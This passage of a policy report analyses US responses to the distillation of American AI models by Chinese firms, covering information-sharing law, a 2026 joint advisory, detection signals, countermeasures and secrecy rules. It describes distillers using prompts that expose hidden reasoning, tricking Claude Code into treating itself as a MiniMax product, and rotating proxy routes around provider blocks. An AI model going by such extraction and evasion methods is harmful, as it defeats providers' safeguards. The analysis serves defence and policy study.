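The nearest equivalent for theft is an executive order on cybersecurity that President Obama signed in February 2013. It directed the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies promptly write unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific American targets, and to set up a process for sending each report to the target. It also provided for sending classified reports to critical infrastructure companies authorised to receive them. The order supports warning a hacked laboratory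 but does not give the laboratory a right to a warning. It fits distillation less well, because a company that buys accounts under false names may never break into a network.

### What the laboratories can send back

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to make companies less afraid of handing evidence to the agencies. The act encourages them to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and one another, and it is voluntary. (People often call it CISA 2015, though it has no special connection with the agency's name.)

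Without the act, customers might sue a company for disclosing their data when it reports an attack, and a journalist or competitor might obtain the report under a freedom-of-information law. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the act shields companies from both, and that they keep their legal privilege and trade-secret protection when they share information. Trade-secret protection matters to a laboratory whose logs may reveal how its model works. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the act also overrides conflicting state laws.

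To qualify for these protections, a company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. To get full protection from lawsuits when it reports to the government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA operates. A laboratory that sends the same indicators straight to the FBI is still covered by the act's confidentiality rules, but it may not get full protection from lawsuits. The government may use what it receives for cybersecurity and to investigate a short list of crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

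Distillation is an awkward fit for the act, which excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer's terms of service, because the laboratories have mostly alleged breaches of terms. They still have a fairly good case for using the act. Business customers do not sign consumer terms, and a distiller who uses false identities, or deceptive prompts that expose a model's hidden reasoning, is defeating a security control. It would be much harder to apply the act to a customer who gives a real name and merely ignores a ban on training rival models. A cautious lawyer could hesitate over data that includes both kinds of conduct.

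Congress has not given companies a stable law. The act expired at the end of September 2025, took effect again on 12 November and lapsed for a few days after 30 January 2026. On 3 February Trump signed an extension to 30 September that also covered the earlier gap. In August the Senate voted 90 to 6 for a stopgap budget that extended the act to 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*. The House approved the extension in September.

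A longer renewal has wide support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held it up over free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House put an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, thirty-five business associations urged congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the extension, when the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version of the bill. Industry groups have also told House leaders that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the act.

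Sharing remains legal after a lapse, but a laboratory's lawyers have to assess each disclosure under older laws, and a day's delay can give a distiller enough time to replace its accounts. On 12 November, with the deadline a month away, the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

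The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before NSTM-4, would require the executive branch to set up a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to report distillation attacks. The bill provides mainly for reports to the government, but Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice.

### The AI sharing centre

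Many industries pool their warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. A bank that spots a new attack sends the details to the financial ISAC, which removes the bank's name and alerts the other members. The government can also send its own warnings to an ISAC, reaching a whole industry through one contact.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported that Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and the National Cyber Director's office. Seven months later it was still in development. Andersen, a CISA official, said that officials did not want to duplicate what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CyberScoop reported that he could give no timeline.

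The existing arrangements leave gaps, although duplication is a fair concern. The AI Action Plan called for the centre to share AI-security threat information across critical infrastructure, so its members would include many organisations that only use AI. A hospital, for example, needs to know that someone can manipulate its diagnostic software but has little use for a list of payment cards linked to distillation. Without a separate group for developers, the centre might do little about model theft even once it opens.

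CISA created new councils for exchanges between government and industry in summer 2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes a framework with four types of council, set up for an initial two years. The councils could give laboratories a place to talk to officials, but the framework is for critical infrastructure, where AI developers still have no sector of their own.

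### The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

The laboratories already have their own small group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sharing information is particularly useful against distillation, because a reseller that loses its accounts at one company can move to another. If Anthropic passes on the payment details and network addresses behind a group of fraudulent accounts, OpenAI can search for them before the group has collected much data.

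According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the laboratories told each other about distillation. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors because sharing information about customers, prices or plans can help them divide a market. Sending a rival the address of a fraudulent account should carry little antitrust risk. But if several laboratories agreed to refuse service to a reseller that also had hundreds of honest clients, the reseller could accuse them of a boycott.

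An article in Just Security says that courts would probably allow narrow exchanges, since they would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. But each exchange would need its own analysis, and a company's lawyers have little to gain from approving a doubtful case. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance that would settle the matter in advance.

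In 2014 the two agencies stated that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing about cybersecurity, and the 2015 act then wrote an exemption into law. That exemption should protect laboratories when they exchange indicators of a break-in, but it is again unclear whether evidence of distillation counts as a cyber threat indicator. In NSTM-4 the White House promises to enable "the private sector to better coordinate", but a memorandum cannot grant an exemption from antitrust law. Joint guidance from the two agencies, like their 2014 statement, would give companies more confidence, though only Congress could bind a later administration or stop a private lawsuit.

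### Complaints about warnings, and the dispute with Anthropic

The frontier laboratories seem to have said little in public about the quality of the warnings they get, perhaps because a detailed complaint would reveal what the warnings contained. Other recipients have been more open. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's records of its notifications to hacking victims were incomplete and unreliable. Most of the victims the auditors interviewed spoke well of the bureau, but some complained that a warning had come late or lacked the detail they needed to fix the problem.

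Industry groups make similar demands when they lobby for the 2015 act. Tatyana Bolton, who leads a coalition of companies that protect industrial control systems, asked in July for a long-term renewal instead of repeated short extensions, so that both sides could use "actionable, timely, and relevant information", Federal News Network reported. Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion center the same month in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Fusion centers generally have analysts from different organizations work on the same information. This could shorten the chain of reviews if some of the companies' analysts had clearances.

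The agencies usually answer that the exchange already benefits both sides. Kristina Walter, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that working with companies let the NSA "better understand the malicious activity and help them defend it". She also rejected the idea that cooperation made companies a target, because foreign states were attacking them anyway. This is a reasonable argument for cooperating, but it does not address warnings that arrive too late. Andersen defended the slow progress on the AI-ISAC by saying that the government wanted to "get that relationship right".

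The government's relations with Anthropic, one of the best-informed laboratories, became much worse in 2026. Early in the year the Defense Department clashed with the company, which refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Gold reported that the administration later imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, then lifted them. She wrote that the administration's approach to new models looked haphazard and had led the industry to ask for more consistent rules.

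NSPM-11 shows how such a dispute could affect warnings. It requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the White House text lists "threat intelligence sharing" among the possible grounds. The drafters evidently saw that ending a contract could also cut off a source of intelligence. The FBI can call a victim without a contract, but a company that loses its classified work may also lose the cleared staff who could hear the full warning.

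No agency is known to have withheld a warning from Anthropic because of the dispute. The company also kept reporting what it found. Its later letter to lawmakers about Alibaba covered activity up to 5 June, the day Trump signed NSPM-11. Any damage is more likely to be in the information the two sides no longer volunteer. A security team that expects its next call from Washington to be about export controls has less reason to mention a suspicious log-in that may be harmless.

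## The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies that they said had been extracting the abilities of American AI models since at least late 2024. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies backed accusations that had previously come mainly from the laboratories, Congress and the White House. They added their own judgement that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation. They did not give the evidence for their findings on each company, and a few details cannot be right as written. For example, they listed models that DeepSeek had supposedly distilled by mid-2025, but at least three of those models came out later.

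### The six companies

The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They gave few figures for individual companies but specified dates, models and purposes. The table follows their account, and the details on Z.AI come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). "Agentic" functions let a model carry out a task in several steps, often with software tools.

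| Company | Period | American models named | What it sought, and for which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, question answering and agentic functions, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
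| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, and image and character creation, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, two Claude models and three Gemini models | Reasoning steps, software engineering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five from the GPT-5 series | Coding and agentic functions, for Step 4 |
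| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The most serious charge for the laboratories is probably that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) says Anthropic built Fable to give the public some of the abilities of Mythos, its restricted cybersecurity model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that Michael Kratsios of the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable in June.

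Some of the activity the agencies describe is not distillation. MiniMax's developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and improve the company's own software. They also tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. This broke Anthropic's ban on use from China, but an engineer who accepts Claude's code is not training a model on it.

CyberScoop wrote that the companies had distilled the models "illegally". The agencies made the narrower charge that the companies had gained unauthorised access and so violated the laboratories' terms of use.

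### How the requests got through, and how to spot them

According to the agencies, the distillers send requests through the laboratories' own programming interfaces, through cloud companies that host the models, and through aggregators, which sell access to many models through one account and strip out details about the user. The distillers also use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" to hide which country a request comes from. To save money, they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers.

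Central software sends each request through a working route with quota left, and switches routes when a provider blocks one. The distillers also test the quality of the answers, in case a provider has started to tamper with them.

Help Net Security lists the signs that the agencies want providers to look for:

- use around the clock, without the pauses and variation of human work;
- an unusual ratio of subscriptions to use of the programming interface;
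- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once;
- accounts that act together;
- sudden changes in the metadata that identifies a user.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A software company may leave automated programming tools running all night, and a keen new subscriber can hit the limit on the first day. They are much more useful in combination, which is how Anthropic found the networks it reported in February.

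These measures may fail against a method that Anthropic described in a threat report on 10 September, two days after the advisory. The report said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 questions in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mostly in Singapore and Japan, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Because the questions came from ordinary users, their wording and timing would give a provider little help in detecting them, though it could still notice that the accounts belonged together.

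### Altered answers and honest customers

The agencies recommended that providers take three immediate actions: watch for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and compare findings with cloud companies and aggregators. Altering answers is the most contentious of these because a customer may never find out about it.

Help Net Security describes two levels of response. When a provider only suspects distillation, it can show less of the model's reasoning, reach the correct answer by different routes or vary the style, all of which make the answers less useful as training data. It can also send the customer to a weaker model without telling them. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it can alter the answers themselves, again without notice. The agencies also suggested differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to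 a model's outputs, and acknowledged that stronger protection can make a model less accurate.

Customers who lose their accounts know it and can complain, but those secretly given a weaker model may conclude that the product is poor, or use a bad answer without knowing that a better one was available. In the earlier example of a million accounts, more than ten in eleven of those flagged belonged to honest customers, so a provider that altered the answers to every flagged account would mostly be giving honest customers worse service.

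The distillers are also better equipped to notice altered answers. The agencies say that these companies run sophisticated checks to detect countermeasures and can switch routes automatically. Ordinary customers do neither, so altered answers could harm an honest business more than they harm Alibaba, unless the provider makes very subtle changes or alters answers only for accounts it is sure are distilling.

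Because safety testers often send thousands of similar prompts that try to expose a model's reasoning or get past its restrictions, a provider may quietly switch them to a weaker model. The testers may then report that the stronger model lacks a dangerous ability. The agencies advised providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This protects an institute with a contract, but a provider may not know that a graduate student with an ordinary account is a safety researcher.

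### What "likely" means

The agencies stated as fact that the distillation occurred and used a probability term only for the Chinese government's part in it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for intelligence analysis, assigns such terms the following probability ranges.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1 to 5 per cent |
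| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5 to 20 per cent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20 to 45 per cent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45 to 55 per cent |
| Likely | Probable | 55 to 80 per cent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80 to 95 per cent |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95 to 99 per cent |

On this scale, the agencies put the chance that the Chinese government was aware at between 55 and 80 per cent. At the middle of that range, about one such judgement in three should be wrong. The directive binds the NSA and the FBI's intelligence arm but not CISA, so the three may have used the word more loosely, though this is not very plausible.

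Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement separately from its probability, based on how good their sources are and how well they agree. They can judge something likely with low confidence if a single doubtful report points that way. The agencies stated this judgement twice and gave no confidence level either time, so a reader cannot tell whether it rests on a well-placed source or on general reasoning about how China's government supervises its technology companies.

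The two statements also differ slightly. In their summary, the agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted the data "likely with Chinese government awareness". Later they wrote that China's AI sector had turned to distillation as a strategy, likely with the government's knowledge. Officials could know that distillation was common without knowing about StepFun's use of Claude. If they had a 90 per cent chance of knowing about each company, and each case were independent, the chance that they knew about all six would be only 53 per cent. In practice the cases are surely linked, since an official who follows one company probably follows others, but the statement about the whole sector is still easier to support.

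The agencies also did not say which officials knew, or when. Newspapers around the world reported OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025, so somebody in the Chinese government had almost certainly heard about distillation by the next day. The agencies presumably meant more than this, since otherwise they would have used a stronger word than "likely". They may have meant that officials knew from the companies themselves, or knew before the public did.

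Awareness is the weakest form of involvement that the agencies could have alleged. A ministry official who reads that MiniMax trains on Claude's answers is aware of it. If he tells MiniMax to carry on, he has approved it, and if the ministry orders MiniMax to copy Claude's programming skills, it has directed the work. Officials can also support a company with money, chips, accounts or protection without knowing that it distils, so evidence of a subsidy doesn't establish awareness. Evidence of awareness doesn't establish approval either, because an official who knows and does nothing may see no reason to enforce an American company's terms of service.

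Some reporters went further than the agencies' wording. CyberScoop wrote that China's leaders had "tacitly encouraged but not directed" the practice. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* acknowledged that the agencies had not written "with its blessing" but suggested that they had implied it. The agencies' judgement that the Chinese government was likely aware supports neither reading, and it does not rule out that the government directed the practice.

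### Where the findings may have come from

Part of the advisory appears to come from company data. According to CyberScoop, Moonshot targeted agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* lists all four among the targets that Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic's disclosure also included the resellers and pooled accounts. Where the agencies relied on Anthropic, their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

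The same caution applies to Anthropic's report of 10 September, although it gives the figures that the advisory lacks. *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (Exame, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. The company connected the exchanges because more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. Infobae reports more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in fourteen days of July, and 3.4 million for Z.AI in June and July. If Z.AI's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 3.4 billion tokens, which fits the "billions" that the agencies attributed to it.

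Several other details suggest, but do not prove, that the agencies had evidence beyond what Anthropic had published. StepFun was not among the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February or the seven that Infobae lists from the September report. Yet the agencies named four Claude models that StepFun had used. They may have learned this from data that Anthropic kept private, from a cloud company or reseller, or from foreign intelligence. Anthropic also accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the six companies that the agencies named.

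The names in the model lists are also odd for lists copied from a laboratory's logs, which would normally record exactly which model answered. The agencies listed "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI sold no models under those names. Moonshot's list includes Google's image model twice, once as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and once by its nickname, Nano Banana. Such names could easily appear in a reseller's menu or a Chinese company's labels for its own data. Some of the skills that DeepSeek supposedly extracted, such as "Functional creation optimization", read like translations of headings in a Chinese document.

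The description of the distillers' quality checks is another clue to the agencies' sources. A provider might notice a few test questions, but the software that compares the answers runs on the distiller's own computers. The agencies probably needed a source who had seen this software, or a careful guess by a laboratory's engineers, to describe it as a sophisticated system.

These clues slightly favour the view that the agencies had some access to the Chinese side, perhaps through an informant, intercepted files or a reseller. But a hurried official summarising several laboratories' briefings could also have produced the loose names and the duplicate.

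Some of the advisory's material seems older than the rest. Its paragraph on Alibaba describes late 2025, although Anthropic told senators in June 2026 about 28.8 million exchanges that spring. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* reported that more than 25,000 accounts were behind them. The agencies probably did not base the paragraph mainly on Anthropic's reports, because it omits by far the largest campaign Anthropic had found.

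### Models that did not exist yet

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek kept updating both after their first release, so the name "V3" can refer to any of several models. The table shows which of the twelve American models were already on sale at the time of each main DeepSeek release.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed models that had become available |
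|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o; "GPT-4 Mini" if it means GPT-4o mini |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | No additions |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview; Claude Sonnet 4; "GPT-4 Nano" if it means GPT-4.1 nano |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

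The newer models could have helped to train later versions of "V3", but the agencies' dates still do not fit. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. DeepSeek could not have queried any of these models by mid-2025 unless it had secret access before release, which nobody has alleged. Grok 4, released on 9 July, is a borderline case. The simplest explanation is that the agencies' end date is at least three months too early, perhaps because someone added newer models to an older paragraph.

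The mistake weakens the list as evidence in the original dispute, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent. At most three of the twelve models existed when DeepSeek released the first R1, and none of those was a reasoning model. The list omits OpenAI's o1, whose hidden reasoning was the obvious target in late 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best Claude model for most work at the time. The agencies may have evidence about the first R1 that they left out, but the published list fits the later updates much better than it fits the first R1.

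MiniMax's entry has the same problem. The agencies wrote that the company used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The dates would fit if the agencies meant an update such as M2.1, which came out that December.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that puts almost no limits on their use. Moonshot could download the model, run it on its own machines and train on its answers without a false account or a proxy. The agencies apparently listed every American model they connected with Moonshot's training, whether or not its use broke any rules. If Moonshot ran the model privately, OpenAI would have no logs of it, which is one more reason to suspect that the agencies had a source outside the laboratories.

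### Whether distillation is the "core"

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Under Directive 203, analysts should separate what their sources report from what they infer, and consider alternative explanations. The claim is an inference, but the agencies stated it as fact, without saying how likely it was.

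Alibaba's operators had 151 million exchanges with Claude, or about 43,000 per account if some 3,500 accounts made them all. The total is nearly 190 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A company would be unlikely to make that much effort for a minor benefit. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba turned Claude's exposed reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If Anthropic is right, distillation may well have been central to fine-tuning these models.

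The claim that distillation was central to the whole process is harder to believe. The exchanges Infobae reports for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI total about 190 million. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 190 billion tokens, or 1.3 per cent of what DeepSeek alone used to pretrain V3. At 5,000 tokens each, which is plausible for long reasoning, the share would be just over 6 per cent. A company still has to gather the rest of the data, design the model and find the chips. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), though written for the laboratories that are complaining, states that the student model's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it.

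The number of exchanges is also an imperfect measure of training data. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, like Moonshot, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. DeepSeek picked out people who were using its models through outside tools such as Claude Code and sent their requests to Opus. It could have kept the answers for training, but some of this traffic may have served mainly to give customers a better product than DeepSeek's own. Infobae adds that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and to research model design. Altered reasoning steps would do little to stop a company from using Claude as a research assistant in this way.

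Before the advisory, Toner had doubted that distillation was the main reason Chinese laboratories kept pace, while Mahmood had given it much more weight. Anthropic's newer figures lend some support to Mahmood's view, mostly because of Alibaba, but they do not support the same conclusion for all six companies.

If distillation is the core of these companies' work, their new models should fall noticeably further behind after providers close the accounts and hide their own models' reasoning better. If the gap stays about the same, the agencies overstated their case. A wider gap would not prove them right, because a shortage of chips could also slow the companies down.

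American developers also train models on one another's output. Engadget cited OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk had admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at xAI. xAI's Grok is among the models the agencies want to protect. This does not excuse the use of false accounts, but it means that training on a rival's output is weak evidence that a company cannot build its own models.

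### The $5.6 million

The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost" of data acquired through distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered this the document's sharpest line because the figure had convinced markets that a company could build a frontier model for very little money.

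The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the agencies cite. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Nearly all of it was for pretraining. The final stage, in which answers from another model are most useful, took about 5,000 hours and cost about $10,000. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the total covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

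The agencies are right that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omits the cost of acquiring data, but DeepSeek had already warned that the figure was incomplete. Anyone who quoted it as the full cost of building the model was misled mostly by other people's summaries. Salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips are probably larger omissions than the cost of data.

Distilled data might not have added much to DeepSeek's costs. At GPT-4o's list price in late 2024, $10 per million tokens of output, 10 billion tokens would have cost $100,000, or less than 2 per cent of the published total. Long prompts would have raised that figure, and shared subscriptions would have lowered it. The agencies' complaint makes more sense if the "true cost" means what OpenAI spent to create a model whose answers were worth copying. That is a fair point about who paid for the research, but OpenAI's spending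 does not belong in DeepSeek's accounts.

The advisory's correction to a rival's training budget is of no use to a security engineer, which suggests that the agencies were also writing for investors, politicians and the press. Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, said the campaigns threatened "to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", Help Net Security reported. This is a policy concern, and mixing it with technical findings in an advisory gives sceptics an easy reason to doubt both.

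### Replies from China

The Chinese embassy had rejected the central charge in April, calling the White House's accusation of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The embassy did not address any particular company or model, and it was responding before the agencies gave their judgement about government awareness. The accounts of the advisory in CyberScoop and Help Net Security include no reply from Beijing or any of the six companies.

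DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees a year earlier was more specific, but it concerned only OpenAI's reasoning examples. The agencies' finding covers data from four American companies, and DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o to write legal or creative examples without copying any reasoning. One referee thought R1's method probably worked without OpenAI's help, but that has little bearing on the later versions, for which the agencies' list of models is most plausible.

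## What the agencies withhold from the public, and why

The September advisory named six Chinese companies and dozens of American models, but gave outsiders almost no way to check the connection between them. This is partly because the law bars officials from exposing an informant, freely naming an American company found in surveillance, or publishing a victim's trade secrets. Officials withhold much of the rest by choice, since the President and the Director of National Intelligence can release most intelligence if they want to. They did so after the Sony hack of 2014 and before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

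### The duty to protect sources and methods

The basic rule, in 50 U.S.C. 3024, is that the Director of National Intelligence must protect "intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure", as the text appears on govinfo, the government's publishing site. Older documents cite this rule as subsection (i). It became (h) in December 2025, when Congress removed an earlier subsection, according to Counsel Stack's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*.

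The subsection doesn't define "source." In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court read a similar, older provision to cover anyone who gives the agency information it needs for its work, whether or not the agency had to promise them secrecy. In a case of model theft, that could include an engineer in Beijing, a reseller who hands over a customer list, and perhaps an American laboratory that shares its logs.

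The statute restricts only "unauthorized" disclosures, and the Director may authorise a disclosure. The same subsection requires agencies to write reports with the source details removed, so that the reports can circulate unclassified "to the extent practicable". The Director can delegate these powers only to the principal deputy, so decisions about disclosure depend heavily on who is Director. When President Trump announced in June 2026 that Bill Pulte would run ODNI temporarily, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected that Pulte had "zero relevant experience", according to Shutt in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

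Narrower laws leave less room for disclosure. An official who learns a covert agent's identity from classified information and deliberately reveals it commits a crime under a provision in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Protection of Certain National Security Information* (2024). The CIA is also exempt from any law that would require it to disclose its organisation or its employees' names, according to Civic Source's *Protection of nature of Agency's functions*.

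### Classification and the originator

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs classification. An official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it concerns one of several listed subjects, such as intelligence methods or foreign relations. Information is classified as secret if the expected damage is "serious" and top secret if it is "exceptionally grave". Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

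The originator's veto covers public documents as well as private warnings, so the FBI can't quote an NSA intercept in an advisory unless the NSA agrees. Three agencies signed the September advisory, and others may have supplied reporting, so the published text may be roughly what the most cautious of them would accept. The Director can override an originator on sources and methods after consulting that agency's head, and the President can override everyone. Neither can do much if an ally stops sharing intelligence because its secrets were published.

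The order also lets officials release properly classified information when the public interest outweighs the damage, though this is expected only in exceptional cases. Congress has passed laws to encourage declassification, but they don't reduce the agencies' power to classify, according to PolicyRisk's *Protection of national security information and other information*.

### Surveillance and Americans' data

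Some of what the agencies know about Chinese laboratories may come from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows them to require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A DeepSeek engineer with an American email account would be an obvious target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of about 350,000 Section 702 targets in 2025.

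A laboratory that stores foreign customers' conversations might count as a provider under Section 702, though no public ruling has settled this. If it counts as one, the government could order it to hand over a Chinese user's prompts and to keep the order secret. The laboratory could not then tell the public what it had given the agencies.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March, which the Brennan Center for Justice calculates will last until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In mid-November Congress had still not decided whether to renew the power in the annual defence bill. While renewal is undecided, officials have a reason to publicise what Section 702 produces, but secrecy prevents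 them from explaining most of it.

The act limits what agencies can do with the results. Court-approved procedures generally require them to leave out American companies' names, as NSA reports normally do. Suppose an intercept shows that a reseller in Texas sold Claude accounts to StepFun. The agencies could describe the sale in an advisory, but they would need a good reason to name the reseller. To use the intercept in a criminal case, prosecutors need the Attorney General's approval and must notify the defendant.

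Foreigners have some protection too. Under the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), agencies may share a foreigner's personal information from intercepts only if they could share the same kind of information about an American. Before giving it to anyone outside the government, they must consider the harm it could do. Agencies can therefore name Moonshot more easily than they can name the Moonshot employee who ran the accounts.

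Civil liberties groups want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches Section 702 data for Americans' communications. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the FBI also uses them to find victims. In 2021 it ran about 1.9 million search terms connected with potential victims of foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. A laboratory under attack has done nothing wrong, so the FBI could not show probable cause against it. A warrant rule would need an exception for victims, or for those who consent, to avoid delaying warnings.

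### Victims' secrets and criminal trials

Under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. A laboratory's detection rules and customer records would probably qualify. The evidence that would best convince a sceptic is often what the laboratory uses to catch the next distiller. The laboratory can agree to publication, and Anthropic has published a good deal itself, so the act matters most when a company prefers to keep quiet.

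A pending prosecution further restricts what agencies can disclose. Federal rules keep grand jury proceedings secret, and prosecutors may keep an indictment sealed until they can make an arrest. An agency that knows about such a case might leave a company out of an advisory for months, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether the agency was withholding evidence or had none.

At trial, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 applies. Congress passed it to stop "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court unless the government drops the case. It works roughly as follows:

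1. Before trial, prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defence present, to let them remove classified details from the documents they hand over, or to replace them with a summary.
2. The defendant must give notice of any classified information he expects to reveal.
3. The judge decides, usually in a closed hearing, what is relevant and admissible.
4. Prosecutors can offer a substitute, such as an admission of the fact in question. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant substantially as able to defend himself.
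5. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge can exclude a witness's testimony, drop a charge or dismiss the whole indictment.

The act does not let prosecutors convict someone on evidence he never sees. If the NSA had intercepted a Chinese official ordering an engineer to steal a model, prosecutors would have to reveal the intercept or prove the order by other means. They could also charge only theft of trade secrets, which does not require proof of a link to a foreign government. In Linwei Ding's case, Judge Chhabria could rule only on what the jury had heard. Weak public evidence of a foreign state's role in such a case may mean that the agencies know nothing, or that they know something they won't disclose in court.

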